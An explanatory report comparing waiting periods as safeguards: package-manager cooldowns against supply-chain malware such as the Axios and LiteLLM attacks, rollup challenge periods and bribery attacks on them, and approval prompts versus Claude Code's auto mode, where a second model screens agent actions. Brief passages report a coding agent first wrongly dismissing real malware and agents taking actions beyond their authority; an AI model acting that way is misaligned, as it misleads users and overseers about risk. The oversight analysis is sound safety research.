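| Nx ("s1ngularity"), August 2025 | About 2 hours | About 4 hours |

Axios, which programs use to send requests over the web, has more than 100 million downloads a week. Attackers put malware in a separate helper package and made Axios depend on it. They published the helper at 23:59 UTC on March 30. The security company Socket's scanner flagged it six minutes later, 16 minutes before the first poisoned version of Axios came out, but npm didn't remove the Axios releases until about 03:15. In the LiteLLM and Telnyx cases, about half of the exposure also came after the first report. Removing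 malicious packages faster would shorten the necessary wait, just as detecting them faster would.

When pnpm introduced its cooldown, it said that most malicious releases are removed within an hour. That looks optimistic compared with these five cases, but Datadog is right that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both the Axios and s1ngularity attacks.

Larger samples include slower attacks. William Woodruff, who created the security checker zizmor, popularized the term "dependency cooldown" in November 2025 with an analysis of ten attacks. A critical reply, *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), quotes his finding that eight of the ten had a window of less than a week and that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. Woodruff called the sample very small, and it consisted of well-publicized attacks, including those on chalk, Nx and XZ Utils, a compression tool in which a trusted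 maintainer had planted a backdoor. Insanitybit says the XZ backdoor took five weeks to discover.

*Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, by daniakash, surveys 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, the ones developers were most likely to have heard of. It counts an attack as blocked by a seven-day wait if the bad release was gone within seven days. By that test, the wait would have blocked 11 of the incidents, reduced the damage from two, and made no difference to eight. But five of those eight had little to do with package releases. Four were attacks through other channels, such as the SolarWinds breach, and one was Log4Shell, an unintentional bug. Without those five, the wait would have blocked 11 of 16.

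These two samples are not independent. They share at least five attacks, and the "review of 21 widely reported supply chain incidents" that GitHub cites in support of its default appears to be daniakash's survey. All of this evidence also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered, and it favors attacks on popular packages, which attract more scrutiny than obscure ones. GitHub's database recorded more than 6,500 advisories about malware on npm in the year ending May 2026. Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages with deceptive names, which is a different threat, but the number of advisories still shows how few cases the well-known samples contain.

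### One, three or seven days

The survey's times are rough, but they are enough to compare the usual settings. The table covers the 16 relevant incidents and, for Nx, uses the four hours that Nx reported instead of the survey's one day.

| Cooldown | Attacks blocked, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 |
| 3 days | 8 to 10 |
| 7 days | 11 |

The three-day figure is uncertain because the survey gives "about 3 days" for one attack and only "days" for another. A poisoned package connected with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, lasted about five days and is the clearest case for waiting a full week. The survey omits the attacks on chalk, LiteLLM and Telnyx. Adding them would raise the share of attacks blocked from 44% to 53% for a one-day wait and from 69% to 74% for a seven-day wait.

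The basic rule for setting the length of a hold is to weigh the attacks that one more day would catch against the harm the extra delay would do. The first day catches seven attacks. Each day from the fourth to the seventh catches, on average, between a quarter and three quarters of an attack, which is about a ninth of the first day's catch at best and a twenty-eighth at worst. If a project loses nothing by waiting for a routine update, even that small reduction in risk justifies the longer hold. If the update fixes something that customers complain about every day, a one-day hold provides most of the benefit of waiting.

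The curve is not exponential. If it were, with 7 of 16 attacks caught on the first day, 98% would have been caught by the seventh, but the actual figure is 69%. There seem to be two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker steals whatever credentials are available and expects to be found out within hours. In the other, the malicious code stays inactive or reaches few targets, and it goes undetected for weeks. The 2018 attack on event-stream, a JavaScript package, lasted about two months. Extending a cooldown from one week to two would not have stopped it, and few projects would tolerate waiting two months for everything they install.

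### Who finds the bad release if everyone waits?

Somebody has to discover the malware during the wait. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that cooldowns leave this to the people who haven't set one. They become unpaid testers, and everyone else learns to avoid a malicious package after it infects the testers' machines. He considers this unfair and unsustainable. As more people adopt cooldowns, fewer are left to be infected early, and those left are mostly the people who know least about the danger.

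Suppose that malware were detected only when it harmed somebody, like the errors that surface only after release. If every user waited seven days before installing a new version, the detection curve would stay at zero for seven days. Then everyone would install the malicious version at about the same time. The cooldown would have delayed the attack without reducing it, and the first wave of victims would be much larger than it is today.

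In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, posted under the name yossarian, Woodruff answers that security vendors scan new releases before anyone falls victim. He notes that vendors say they can detect compromised packages in advance, and he treats a cooldown as a test of that claim. They also have a commercial reason to look for these packages, since the company that exposes a major attack gets the publicity.

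The record of recent attacks supports him only in part. Scanners raised the first alarms about the Axios attack without relying on evidence from victims. Socket warned about the helper package, and *Behind the Scenes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an automated analyst at the security company StepSecurity rejected the poisoned Axios release as soon as it was published. The analyst flagged, among other things, that Axios now required a package its code never used. StepSecurity's network monitor then confirmed the finding by detecting suspicious traffic from build machines that had already installed the release.

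A FutureSearch engineer whose laptop was infected found the LiteLLM malware because a bug made it start copies of itself until 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop. Without that bug, the attack would probably have gone unnoticed for much longer. The engineer asked the coding agent Claude Code to investigate, and it first concluded that there was no malware and that one of its own processes had run out of control. It found the malicious file after the engineer pressed it to continue. PyPI received 13 reports from users in all.

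People also seem to have been the first to notice the attack in two other cases. Nx thanked members of the community for alerting it to s1ngularity. The discovery of the XZ backdoor began when a user of a test version of the Debian operating system noticed that logins had become slow. So the objection is a serious one, at least for attacks that scanners do not yet check for.

Still, a scanner could have found signs of the LiteLLM attack without running the malware. The poisoned version had no matching release in the project's public code repository, and Axios showed a similar mismatch. A scanner that compared published packages with their repositories would have had a good chance of raising the alarm within three days, even if every user had been waiting to install them. This is an inference from the evidence left behind, since nobody can test what would have happened if every user had waited.

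Attackers can adapt too. Insanitybit objects that Woodruff's sample comes from a time when attackers expected their targets to update quickly. If everyone waited a week, an attacker could write malware that does nothing for eight days. Scanners might respond by running packages on a machine with a false clock, and attackers might then check the time elsewhere. Woodruff agrees that the defense will probably weaken, and says he would have considered even half the measured effect extremely good. That seems reasonable for a defense that is so easy to adopt, but the likely weakening makes the 11 of 16 a poor forecast.

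Paterson would move the wait from the user to the registry. In his proposal, a new version would enter an upload queue where scanners and volunteers could examine it, and nobody could install it in the ordinary way until it left the queue. This removes the free-rider problem, because the queue protects everyone for the same length of time. It also prevents some accidental bypasses, such as when a developer runs an installation command outside the project that has the cooldown. Debian already has a similar system, in which a new package normally spends two to 10 days in an unstable version of the operating system before moving to the testing version. Gem.coop, a small community registry for the Ruby language, offers a feed that delays new packages by 48 hours.

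A queue would also let the registry warn a package's maintainers that a release was coming, and a maintainer who hadn't made one would know that something was wrong. This might not have worked for Axios, because the attacker had changed the email address on the stolen account, though a message to the other maintainers could have helped. In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad suggests releasing each update to a small share of users first. Some users would still be the first to install a bad release, but they would be chosen at random rather than because they didn't know about the cooldown setting.

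### Security fixes

Sometimes the older version of a package is more dangerous than the new one. When a maintainer fixes a security flaw and publishes the details, attackers learn about it too, and a project that waits a week to update stays vulnerable for that week. The formula's delay term is then the daily chance that somebody exploits the flaw, multiplied by the damage.

A rough calculation with invented rates suggests that urgent fixes should skip the wait. Suppose one new release in 100,000 is poisoned, a three-day cooldown would stop 60% of those, and a poisoned package does as much damage as an exploited flaw. Waiting would then prevent a compromise about six times in a million. That is worthwhile only if the flaw being fixed has less than about a one in 500,000 chance of being exploited each day. Even if one release in 1,000 were poisoned, the threshold would be one in 5,000 a day.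 For a widely known flaw in a program that faces the internet, the chance of exploitation is very likely above both thresholds. A flaw in a part of the package that the project never uses may carry no risk, in which case waiting does no harm.

In *patch fast let it bake*, Heffner also argues for treating fixes for known flaws separately from ordinary new releases, and most tools do. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately and tells pnpm and Yarn to ignore their own cooldowns for those updates, so that a project's settings don't block the fix. Renovate, another update bot, also skips its wait for security updates, but one of its developers argued in the discussion with Woodruff that the installer should keep blocking a new version until a person overrides it. This gives more protection against a fix that contains malicious code, but it delays the repair of real flaws.

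Hex, which installs packages for the Elixir language, has something closer to an adaptive hold, a wait that lengthens, shortens or begins according to evidence about the particular action or the agent's recent record. It lifts the cooldown on a package when the version a project already uses has a security advisory or its publisher has withdrawn that version. The wait then depends on evidence about that version, and users don't have to remember to add an exemption or remove it later.

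Attackers can try to exploit any exemption from the waiting period. Insanitybit describes how an attacker could publish a malicious version of a package and also report a security flaw in the previous one, so that users would hurry to install the malware. Woodruff replies that a maintainer has to approve a security advisory on GitHub, which makes the attack harder unless the attacker controls the maintainer's whole account. The attacker in the Axios case did control the maintainer's GitHub account, and used it to delete StepSecurity's public warnings about 20 times. Approving a false advisory would probably have been no harder.

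### Different waits for different updates

Exempting security fixes creates a hold with two tiers, and Dependabot's users can add more. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) introduced separate waits for major, minor and patch updates, which are distinguished by version number. By convention, a major update, such as from 1.9 to 2.0, may break programs that use the package, a minor update adds features, and a patch fixes bugs. A sample configuration from daniakash holds major updates for 14 days, minor ones for seven and patches for three.

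These tiers make sense for avoiding ordinary bugs, since larger changes break more things. They are poorly suited to stopping malware, because whoever publishes a release chooses its number. Attackers have good reason to choose a small version increase, which more projects will accept automatically. The malicious Axios and LiteLLM versions all had patch numbers, and the Nx ones had minor numbers. A three-day wait on patches would still have blocked the Axios and LiteLLM versions, but a project that exempted patches would have been exposed to both.

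Exempting trusted publishers has a similar weakness. VS Code skips its two-hour delay for extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. This spares users a wait for updates that are very probably safe, but the most damaging attacks on packages have used credentials stolen from trusted publishers.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects to using a release's age as a measure of trust. A cooldown delays an urgent fix from a known maintainer as long as it delays a hijacked release, and the post warns that developers learn to bypass controls that slow them down. Sonatype sells a product that rates each new release, quarantines the unusual ones and lets the rest through, which amounts to an adaptive hold. This could work better than any fixed wait if the ratings are accurate, but the post doesn't report how often they miss attacks or raise false alarms.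 The Axios scanners show that quick ratings are possible, and LiteLLM is a reason to keep some waiting time for attacks that such ratings miss.

### What projects actually chose

The best evidence on how people use cooldowns is from Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*. They took the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars (a measure of popularity), kept the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration, and read every change to those configurations from July 2025 to April 2026.

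In those ten months, 135 projects, or 9%, adopted a cooldown. Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026, which may partly reflect the Axios attack. Adopters had a median of 54 Dependabot proposals over the period, compared with 19 for other projects. A project can set a separate wait for each kind of package it uses, so the adopters had 244 general waits in total. Of these, 64% were exactly seven days, and the rest ranged from two to 42 days.

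No project gave up cooldowns entirely. Three projects belonging to Homebrew, an installer for Mac software, removed theirs while investigating why Dependabot had stopped making proposals, and later put them back. The few other removals also followed technical faults. Projects that changed a general wait always lengthened it, and six went from three or four days to seven. This is good evidence that a week's wait causes little annoyance, at least among projects that chose it. The study could not measure how often developers got around the wait by installing a package by hand.

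Fewer than 10% of the configurations used each of the separate waits for major, minor and patch updates, and when projects later changed these settings, they only removed them. Exemptions for particular packages were even rarer, but the reasons for them were clear. Some projects exempted packages that their own organization maintained, and others exempted cryptographic software that needs quick repairs.

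Projects probably choose seven days more because of a software default than because they calculated it. Tanaka and colleagues looked for the reason behind each adoption and found it in 92 cases. Of these, 83 involved security, and 43 followed a warning from an automatic checker such as zizmor. By default, zizmor warns about any cooldown shorter than seven days, so a project has to choose at least a week to clear the warning. They caution that a setting's popularity is not evidence that it is the best one.

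Dependabot began applying a three-day cooldown by default after the study ended. The change immediately covered projects that had never set a cooldown, which made up more than nine out of ten projects in the study's sample.

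## The seven-day challenge period on blockchain rollups

Package cooldowns rely on scanners and volunteers who have no formal role in the release. Blockchain rollups also leave the checking to outsiders, but give those outsiders a formal way to object and put money at stake. The wait is usually about seven days, although a computer can find most errors in minutes.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and each block has limited room. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a rollup as a system that posts its transactions to a parent chain like Ethereum, while separate computers work out the results, such as who owns what. The three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to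 *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

All three began as optimistic rollups, where Ethereum accepts the reported results unless somebody proves them wrong. Someone posts a claim about the rollup's new state, with a deposit. During the challenge period, anyone can post a counterclaim. The two sides then exchange messages through a program on Ethereum, in a process called a fraud proof, until the program determines which claim is correct. The loser forfeits the deposit. Payments within the rollup go through in seconds, but anyone moving money back to Ethereum has to wait until the claim that includes their withdrawal is confirmed.

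The seven-day wait protects against false claims about transaction results, but it doesn't let users reverse a transaction they regret. If an AI agent pays the wrong person on a rollup, the rollup records that payment correctly, so nobody has grounds for a challenge.

### Why the wait is measured in days

The organization L2BEAT monitors rollups and rates their security. Its post *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* says the biggest misconception is that the challenge period reflects how long a dispute takes. A dispute on Optimism has about 70 steps, and the honest side takes half of them. According to a reply to the post, one step takes up to three hours and the others usually take less than five minutes each. The honest side therefore needs about six hours.

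The other days are there in case an attacker keeps the challenger's messages off Ethereum. Validators produce Ethereum's blocks and put up money as a guarantee of good behavior. Attackers who controlled a majority of that money could reject every block containing a challenge until the period ran out. The only remedy would be a fork, in which Ethereum's users switch to a version of the chain that excludes the attackers. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the attack, five days to organize and activate the fork, and one day for the dispute.

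Five days is a guess about how fast people can organize. Ethereum's quickest emergency fork, in 2016, took six days. Another reply to L2BEAT points out that the fork over the DAO, an investment fund robbed that year, took nearly a month. L2BEAT says that, as far as it knows, nobody has discussed such a response in precise detail.

Berger and colleagues study a cheaper attack, in which the attacker bribes whoever is assembling each block to leave the challenger's message out. Suppose that the period lasts T blocks, the defender has to get N messages through, and the defender and attacker can spend D and A. The defender offers D/N for each message. To win, the attacker has to match that offer in all but N − 1 of the blocks. Berger and colleagues prove that the attacker can force a win exactly when

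A ≥ D·(T − N + 1)/N

The estimate for Arbitrum is based on a week of about 50,000 blocks and a dispute that takes up to 60 messages from the honest side. The defender needs about $12 million against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what a successful theft could yield. The amount falls to $5.6 million if 2% of blocks come from validators who use Ethereum's default software, because the attacker would have to fill each of those blocks completely to keep one message out.

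A shorter period makes the defense more expensive. L2BEAT's *Cont*, a discussion paper on shortening the period, considers a rule that would let the defender extend a short period back to seven days with a single message. The table applies the formula to both arrangements, again assuming an attacker with $10 billion.

| Challenge period | Defender's budget if 60 messages must get through | Defender's budget if one message is enough |
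|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2.5 billion | $33 million |
| 1 day | $84 million | $1.4 million |
| 5 days | $17 million | $280,000 |
| 7 days | $12 million | $200,000 |

With exponential detection, each extra hour of waiting adds less protection than the one before. Here the attacker must pay for every block, so doubling the wait roughly doubles the cost of the attack. In the table, a one-day hold that a single objection can extend is also cheaper to defend than a fixed week, which is a strong argument for an adaptive hold, at least against bribery. According to a reply to the discussion paper, analyzing each attack separately isn't enough, because a real attacker could combine bribes with other tactics, such as flooding the challenger's computer with traffic.

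L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* later lowered the minimum to five days for rollups at the middle level of its ratings. Those rollups have a security council that can change their code immediately, so L2BEAT no longer required them to withstand a takeover of Ethereum. It kept seven days for the top level. The five days include one for bribery and four for network failures. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had estimated that the worst such failure in Ethereum's history lasted about 12 hours, and L2BEAT multiplied that by eight to get four days.

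Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum chain, already had a shorter period by accident. Its developers had set the length assuming that Ethereum's blocks were 13 seconds apart. When Ethereum switched to 12 seconds, the wait shrank to six days and eight hours.

An earlier attempt at an adaptive period failed. In 2023 Ed Felten, one of Berger's co-authors, proposed in *Reducing challenge times in rollups* that a program on Ethereum should test for censorship and let rollups accept claims sooner if it found none. To censor transactions, an attacker with a majority would have to discard honest validators' blocks, which leaves gaps in the chain. The test would look for more than 34 gaps in 688 consecutive slots, or about 2.3 hours. But an attacker could wait until it knew it controlled the next 64 slots, when there would be no honest blocks to discard. A longer test would deal with that, but L2BEAT reports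 that the idea was dropped in 2024 because of another possible attack.

### Deriving a one-hour wait

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, propose a rollup for AI agents that buy services from one another. They derive a challenge period much shorter than seven days by adding up the time an honest observer would need to catch a false claim and object to it.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Fetch the data behind the claim | 1 to 5 minutes |
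| Redo the calculation and compare | Less than 1 minute |
| Build the proof | Less than 1 minute |
| Get the proof accepted on the parent chain | Less than 5 minutes |

They put the worst case at 8 to 12 minutes and set the period at one hour, which gives a safety factor of five to seven. The margin allows for outages and restarting a failed monitor. A separate four-hour period applies when one of two agents trading through a private channel closes it, because both agents' computers might be offline at once and would need time to restart and reconnect.

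An operator could use the same method for ordinary agent actions. Suppose a record of each payment reaches a checking program within 10 minutes, the program takes one minute, a clerk responds to its alerts within 30 minutes, and a cancellation takes four minutes. The total is 45 minutes, and a safety factor of five makes the hold 3 hours 45 minutes. Adding up these times is easier than estimating a detection curve from past errors, which an operator with a new agent doesn't have. It also shows which stage is slowest. In this example, speeding up the program would shorten the hold by at most five minutes, but a clerk who responded within 10 minutes would shorten it by 1 hour 40 minutes.

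The method works when a check runs on every action and reliably finishes. The detection curve then stays near zero until the check is done and rises to near its maximum soon afterward. The method works badly when errors surface by chance, or when one stage occasionally takes far longer than usual. For example, if the clerk goes home at 6 p.m., a check can be delayed overnight, which is longer than any reasonable safety factor would cover.

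The sum also leaves out the cost of waiting, so the safety factor must be justified separately. For the $10,000 transfer with a 1% error rate and a delay cost of $2 an hour, extending the hold from 12 minutes to an hour costs $1.60. The expected loss without a hold is $100, so the extension pays for itself if the check would catch more than 1.6% of errors in those extra 48 minutes. That seems likely for a check that often has outages.

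AGNT2's one-hour window is harder to justify when someone is attacking. It allows five minutes for getting the proof accepted, which assumes that nobody is trying to block it. The other rollups wait extra days to guard against such blocking. If the proof is ready 12 minutes into the hour, 240 Ethereum blocks remain. By the bribery formula, a defender who has to get one message through then needs about $4,200 against an attacker spending $1 million, but $42 million against one spending $10 billion. An hour could therefore be reasonable for a small chain but dangerous for a large one, and it is too short to organize a fork on either.

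The sum also includes only one message. Elsewhere, AGNT2 describes a dispute in which the two sides repeatedly narrow down the steps they disagree on. Halving a batch of 250,000 steps until one is left takes 18 rounds. At five minutes a message, the challenger's messages alone could take 90 minutes, so the hour would be too short if it had to cover the whole dispute.

AGNT2 is a proposal, and its prototype doesn't include the program that would judge these disputes. Ruan and Zhang allow 24 hours for disputes on the test network and leave the final settings to later work. They acknowledge that a fraud proof can show that a payment broke the system's rules, but not that a language model gave a bad answer. When a model's output varies from run to run, getting a different answer to a repeated request doesn't prove that the first answer was wrong.

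### Paying somebody else to wait

Users in a hurry can pay a liquidity provider, also called a relayer or solver. The provider sends them money on the destination chain from its own funds and collects repayment later. *Exploiting Liquidity Exhaustion Attacks in Intent-Based Cross-Chain Bridges* (Augusto, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.5 million such transfers, worth $9.24 billion, on three services between June and November 2025. The transfers covered nine blockchains, not all of them rollups.

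Providers have good reason to keep their fees low. *The Price of Interoperability* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 bridges, the services that move money between chains, from 2022 to 2025 and found that the money follows higher returns and is sensitive to cost.

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, charges a percentage fee for fast transfers. Stablecoin Insider lists the September 2026 rates as 0.013% from Base and Optimism and 0.014% from Arbitrum, or $1.30 and $1.40 on $10,000. Circle warns that the fees can change at any time. Its standard transfers are free and take about half an hour rather than a week, because Circle removes the coins from one chain and issues new ones on the other, waiting only until the rollup's data is final on Ethereum. The $1.30 fee therefore saves the user about half an hour, but it also limits what anyone holding USDC would pay to skip the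 week, since a fast transfer avoids that wait too.

Locking up $10,000 for a week at 5% interest costs about $9.60, so a fee of $1.30 would not cover a seven-day wait. Providers wait much less than that. Augusto and colleagues found that two of the services typically repaid them in about 17 minutes. The third, Across, took just over two hours because it checks providers' claims with its own two-hour challenge period. When more money leaves a rollup than enters it, somebody may still have to bring funds back by the seven-day route. Across uses a pool of depositors' money to balance its funds between chains, and warns these depositors that heavy demand may temporarily prevent them from withdrawing.

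The fee also has to cover risk. Across lists three costs for a relayer: transaction charges, the returns it could have earned by using its capital elsewhere, and the chance of losing that capital through a mistake. If the rollup's claim turns out to be false, the provider may never recover the money it has already paid the user. A provider can limit this risk by recalculating the rollup's results from the public data before paying.

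Skipping the hold in this way leaves the check in place, because the official withdrawal still waits for the full challenge period. A user who switches off a coding agent's permission prompts, by contrast, removes the check altogether. The weakness of relying on providers is that they can run out of money. On one service, deBridge, a single provider handled 94% of the transfers that Augusto and colleagues examined on Ethereum. If that provider ran short, users would have to find another service or wait.

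Providers in a similar market for agents' payments would charge much more. A provider that charges 0.013% loses money if more than about one transfer in 7,700 is a total loss. If 1% of an agent's transfers were wrong and the provider could not tell which, it would have to charge at least $100 to advance $10,000. The quote would still be useful to the operator as an outside estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes.

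### Replacing the wait with a proof

A validity proof removes the reason to wait. The rollup proves mathematically that its results follow from its transactions, and a program on Ethereum verifies the proof before accepting the results. These rollups are called ZK rollups, after the "zero-knowledge" proofs they use. The rollup has to produce a validity proof for every batch, whereas a fraud proof is needed only when somebody disputes a claim. The extra computing is worthwhile when it costs less than the delay would, and a single proof can cover many withdrawals.

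Since an upgrade in May 2026, Base has set the wait for withdrawals according to two kinds of evidence. One is a signature from a secure part of a processor that has recalculated the results, and the other is a ZK proof. Base releases withdrawals after one day if both support the same claim. The wait with only one was originally seven days, but Base's *Faster Withdrawals* announced a cut to five, to free liquidity providers' capital sooner and so reduce users' fees.

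This is an adaptive hold, but Base normally supplies only the processor's signature, so a withdrawal gets the one-day wait only if somebody adds a ZK proof. Base says it may include both the signature and a proof from the start in future.

Arbitrum announced a similar plan in August 2026. It would confirm a claim as soon as a ZK proof arrived and a committee vouched for the same result, which would cut the wait from days to hours. If no proof arrived, the existing challenge period would apply, so a failure of the new system would delay confirmation without weakening security. Arbitrum can already produce proofs for real blocks, but it still has to make them cheaper and faster, and the community that governs Arbitrum One has to approve the change. Optimism (2026) is also working with Succinct, a company that makes proof software, to eliminate its challenge period.

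## Approval prompts in Claude Code and the automatic check that replaced them

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own computer. It originally waited for the user's approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as safe but inconvenient, because users couldn't start a large task and walk away. In March 2026, the post introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and the user usually hears nothing unless the agent gets stuck. Anthropic made auto mode the default on individual and team plans in August, and newer versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan.

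### A hold as long as the user's answer

An approval prompt holds a command for as long as the user takes to respond. A programmer watching the screen may answer within two seconds, but if they have gone to lunch, the command waits an hour. If they never answer, the command doesn't run, so the prompt fails safely, like one of Railway's staged deletions.

Approval prompts protect less well when the user is present but doesn't read them. An error in a bank payment or a deleted database can come to light as time passes. A command waiting for approval has had no effects yet, so waiting reveals errors only if the user reads the command, and a user who approves at a glance ends the wait before any can be found.

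Each approval prompt causes only a short wait, but a single task, such as reorganizing the code that logs users in, can trigger dozens of them (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*). The agent is idle during each wait, and the programmer has to break off from other work to answer.

### How users avoided the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how people bypass a hold on an agent. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. About 62% of users had used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all the checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough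 to allow almost anything.

The 62% figure overstates the problem somewhat because it includes anyone who ever clicked "don't ask again", which is a sensible choice for a harmless command that an agent runs often. The 25% figure is more worrying because, from the start, almost no action in those sessions had to wait for a check. Some of those sessions probably ran on isolated machines, where an agent could do little damage. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypassing the checks only on such machines.

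The approval rate is also hard to interpret. If fewer than 3% of an agent's commands are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of them. Anthropic contrasts the 3% rejection rate for commands with a 39% rejection rate for plans, which describe what the agent intends to do before it starts. Users clearly do reject some proposals when they can evaluate them. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, so the gap suggests inattention to commands but doesn't show how much.

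People seem to lose patience with permission prompts as the number of prompts grows, even though each wait lasts only seconds. The bypass formula for other holds assumes instead that they lose patience as a single wait gets longer.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic measured inattention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

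The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with the length of the session. Needless prompts therefore seem to make users less likely to catch a dangerous command later, in addition to taking time to answer. However, part of the decline might be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who had already seen 50 may have been less careful to begin with.

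The experiment has other limits. The testers were working on an artificial project with none of their own code, data or customers at stake, and a programmer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the results are weak evidence about cases where an action is harmful only because the user didn't want it. Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the product that did better. The 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a careful engineer would catch on a live system, but the gap is so large that auto mode would probably still catch more than an ordinary user clicking through prompts.

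### Why people stop reading

In an independent study, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. In 80 of them, the problem arose partly because the user had set the agent to run without approval. Zhong and colleagues explain that these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Like the threads on Railway's forum, these reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often unsupervised sessions go wrong.

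In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. A prompt shows a command, but the user needs to know what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a program containing a poisoned package. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, with no sign that the package will copy the user's secret keys, so even a careful reader would approve it. A waiting period for new packages offers some protection because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the danger in the command.

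Developers describe the same fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said there were too many requests to go through.

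These answers are self-reported and probably flattering, but attention does seem to vary with risk. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A tool that asked only about such actions would get more careful answers than one that asked about everything.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully review the code that agents write, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for failing to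 check actions before approving them, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the finished code.

Warning developers about the risks, for example in a training session about agent accidents, may not make them review approval prompts more carefully either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Neither survey used a representative sample.

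Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance, which could spare them from approving each action, blocked fewer actions that overstepped the agent's authority than either individual approval or review by a model. When participants could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which sent the decisions back to prompts. They then explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions.

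### What a better prompt can do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide better when the approval screen shows more information. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send that auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nobody could tell from this request alone that the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

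In the experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four versions of the screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
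| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing people more information cut unsafe approvals by more than half but roughly doubled decision time. The last two screens contained the same facts and differed only in how they were organized. People shown the organized version decided about five seconds faster and approved fewer unsafe requests. After statistical adjustment, the difference in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase.

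Even with the best screen, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in conditions that should have made them alert. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a working programmer would see, and 12 decisions are too few to cause much fatigue. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with only 20 per version.

Replacing the short description with the fuller, organized version adds about 17 seconds, which costs 47 cents if the user's time is worth $100 an hour, and lowers unsafe approvals by 31 percentage points. Leaving aside the extra refusals of harmless requests, the fuller screen roughly pays for itself when the expected loss from the action is more than about $1.50, such as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,500. The expected loss is well above that for a change to a production database and well below it for most test runs. Using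 the fuller screen for everything would also bring back the fatigue it is supposed to overcome.

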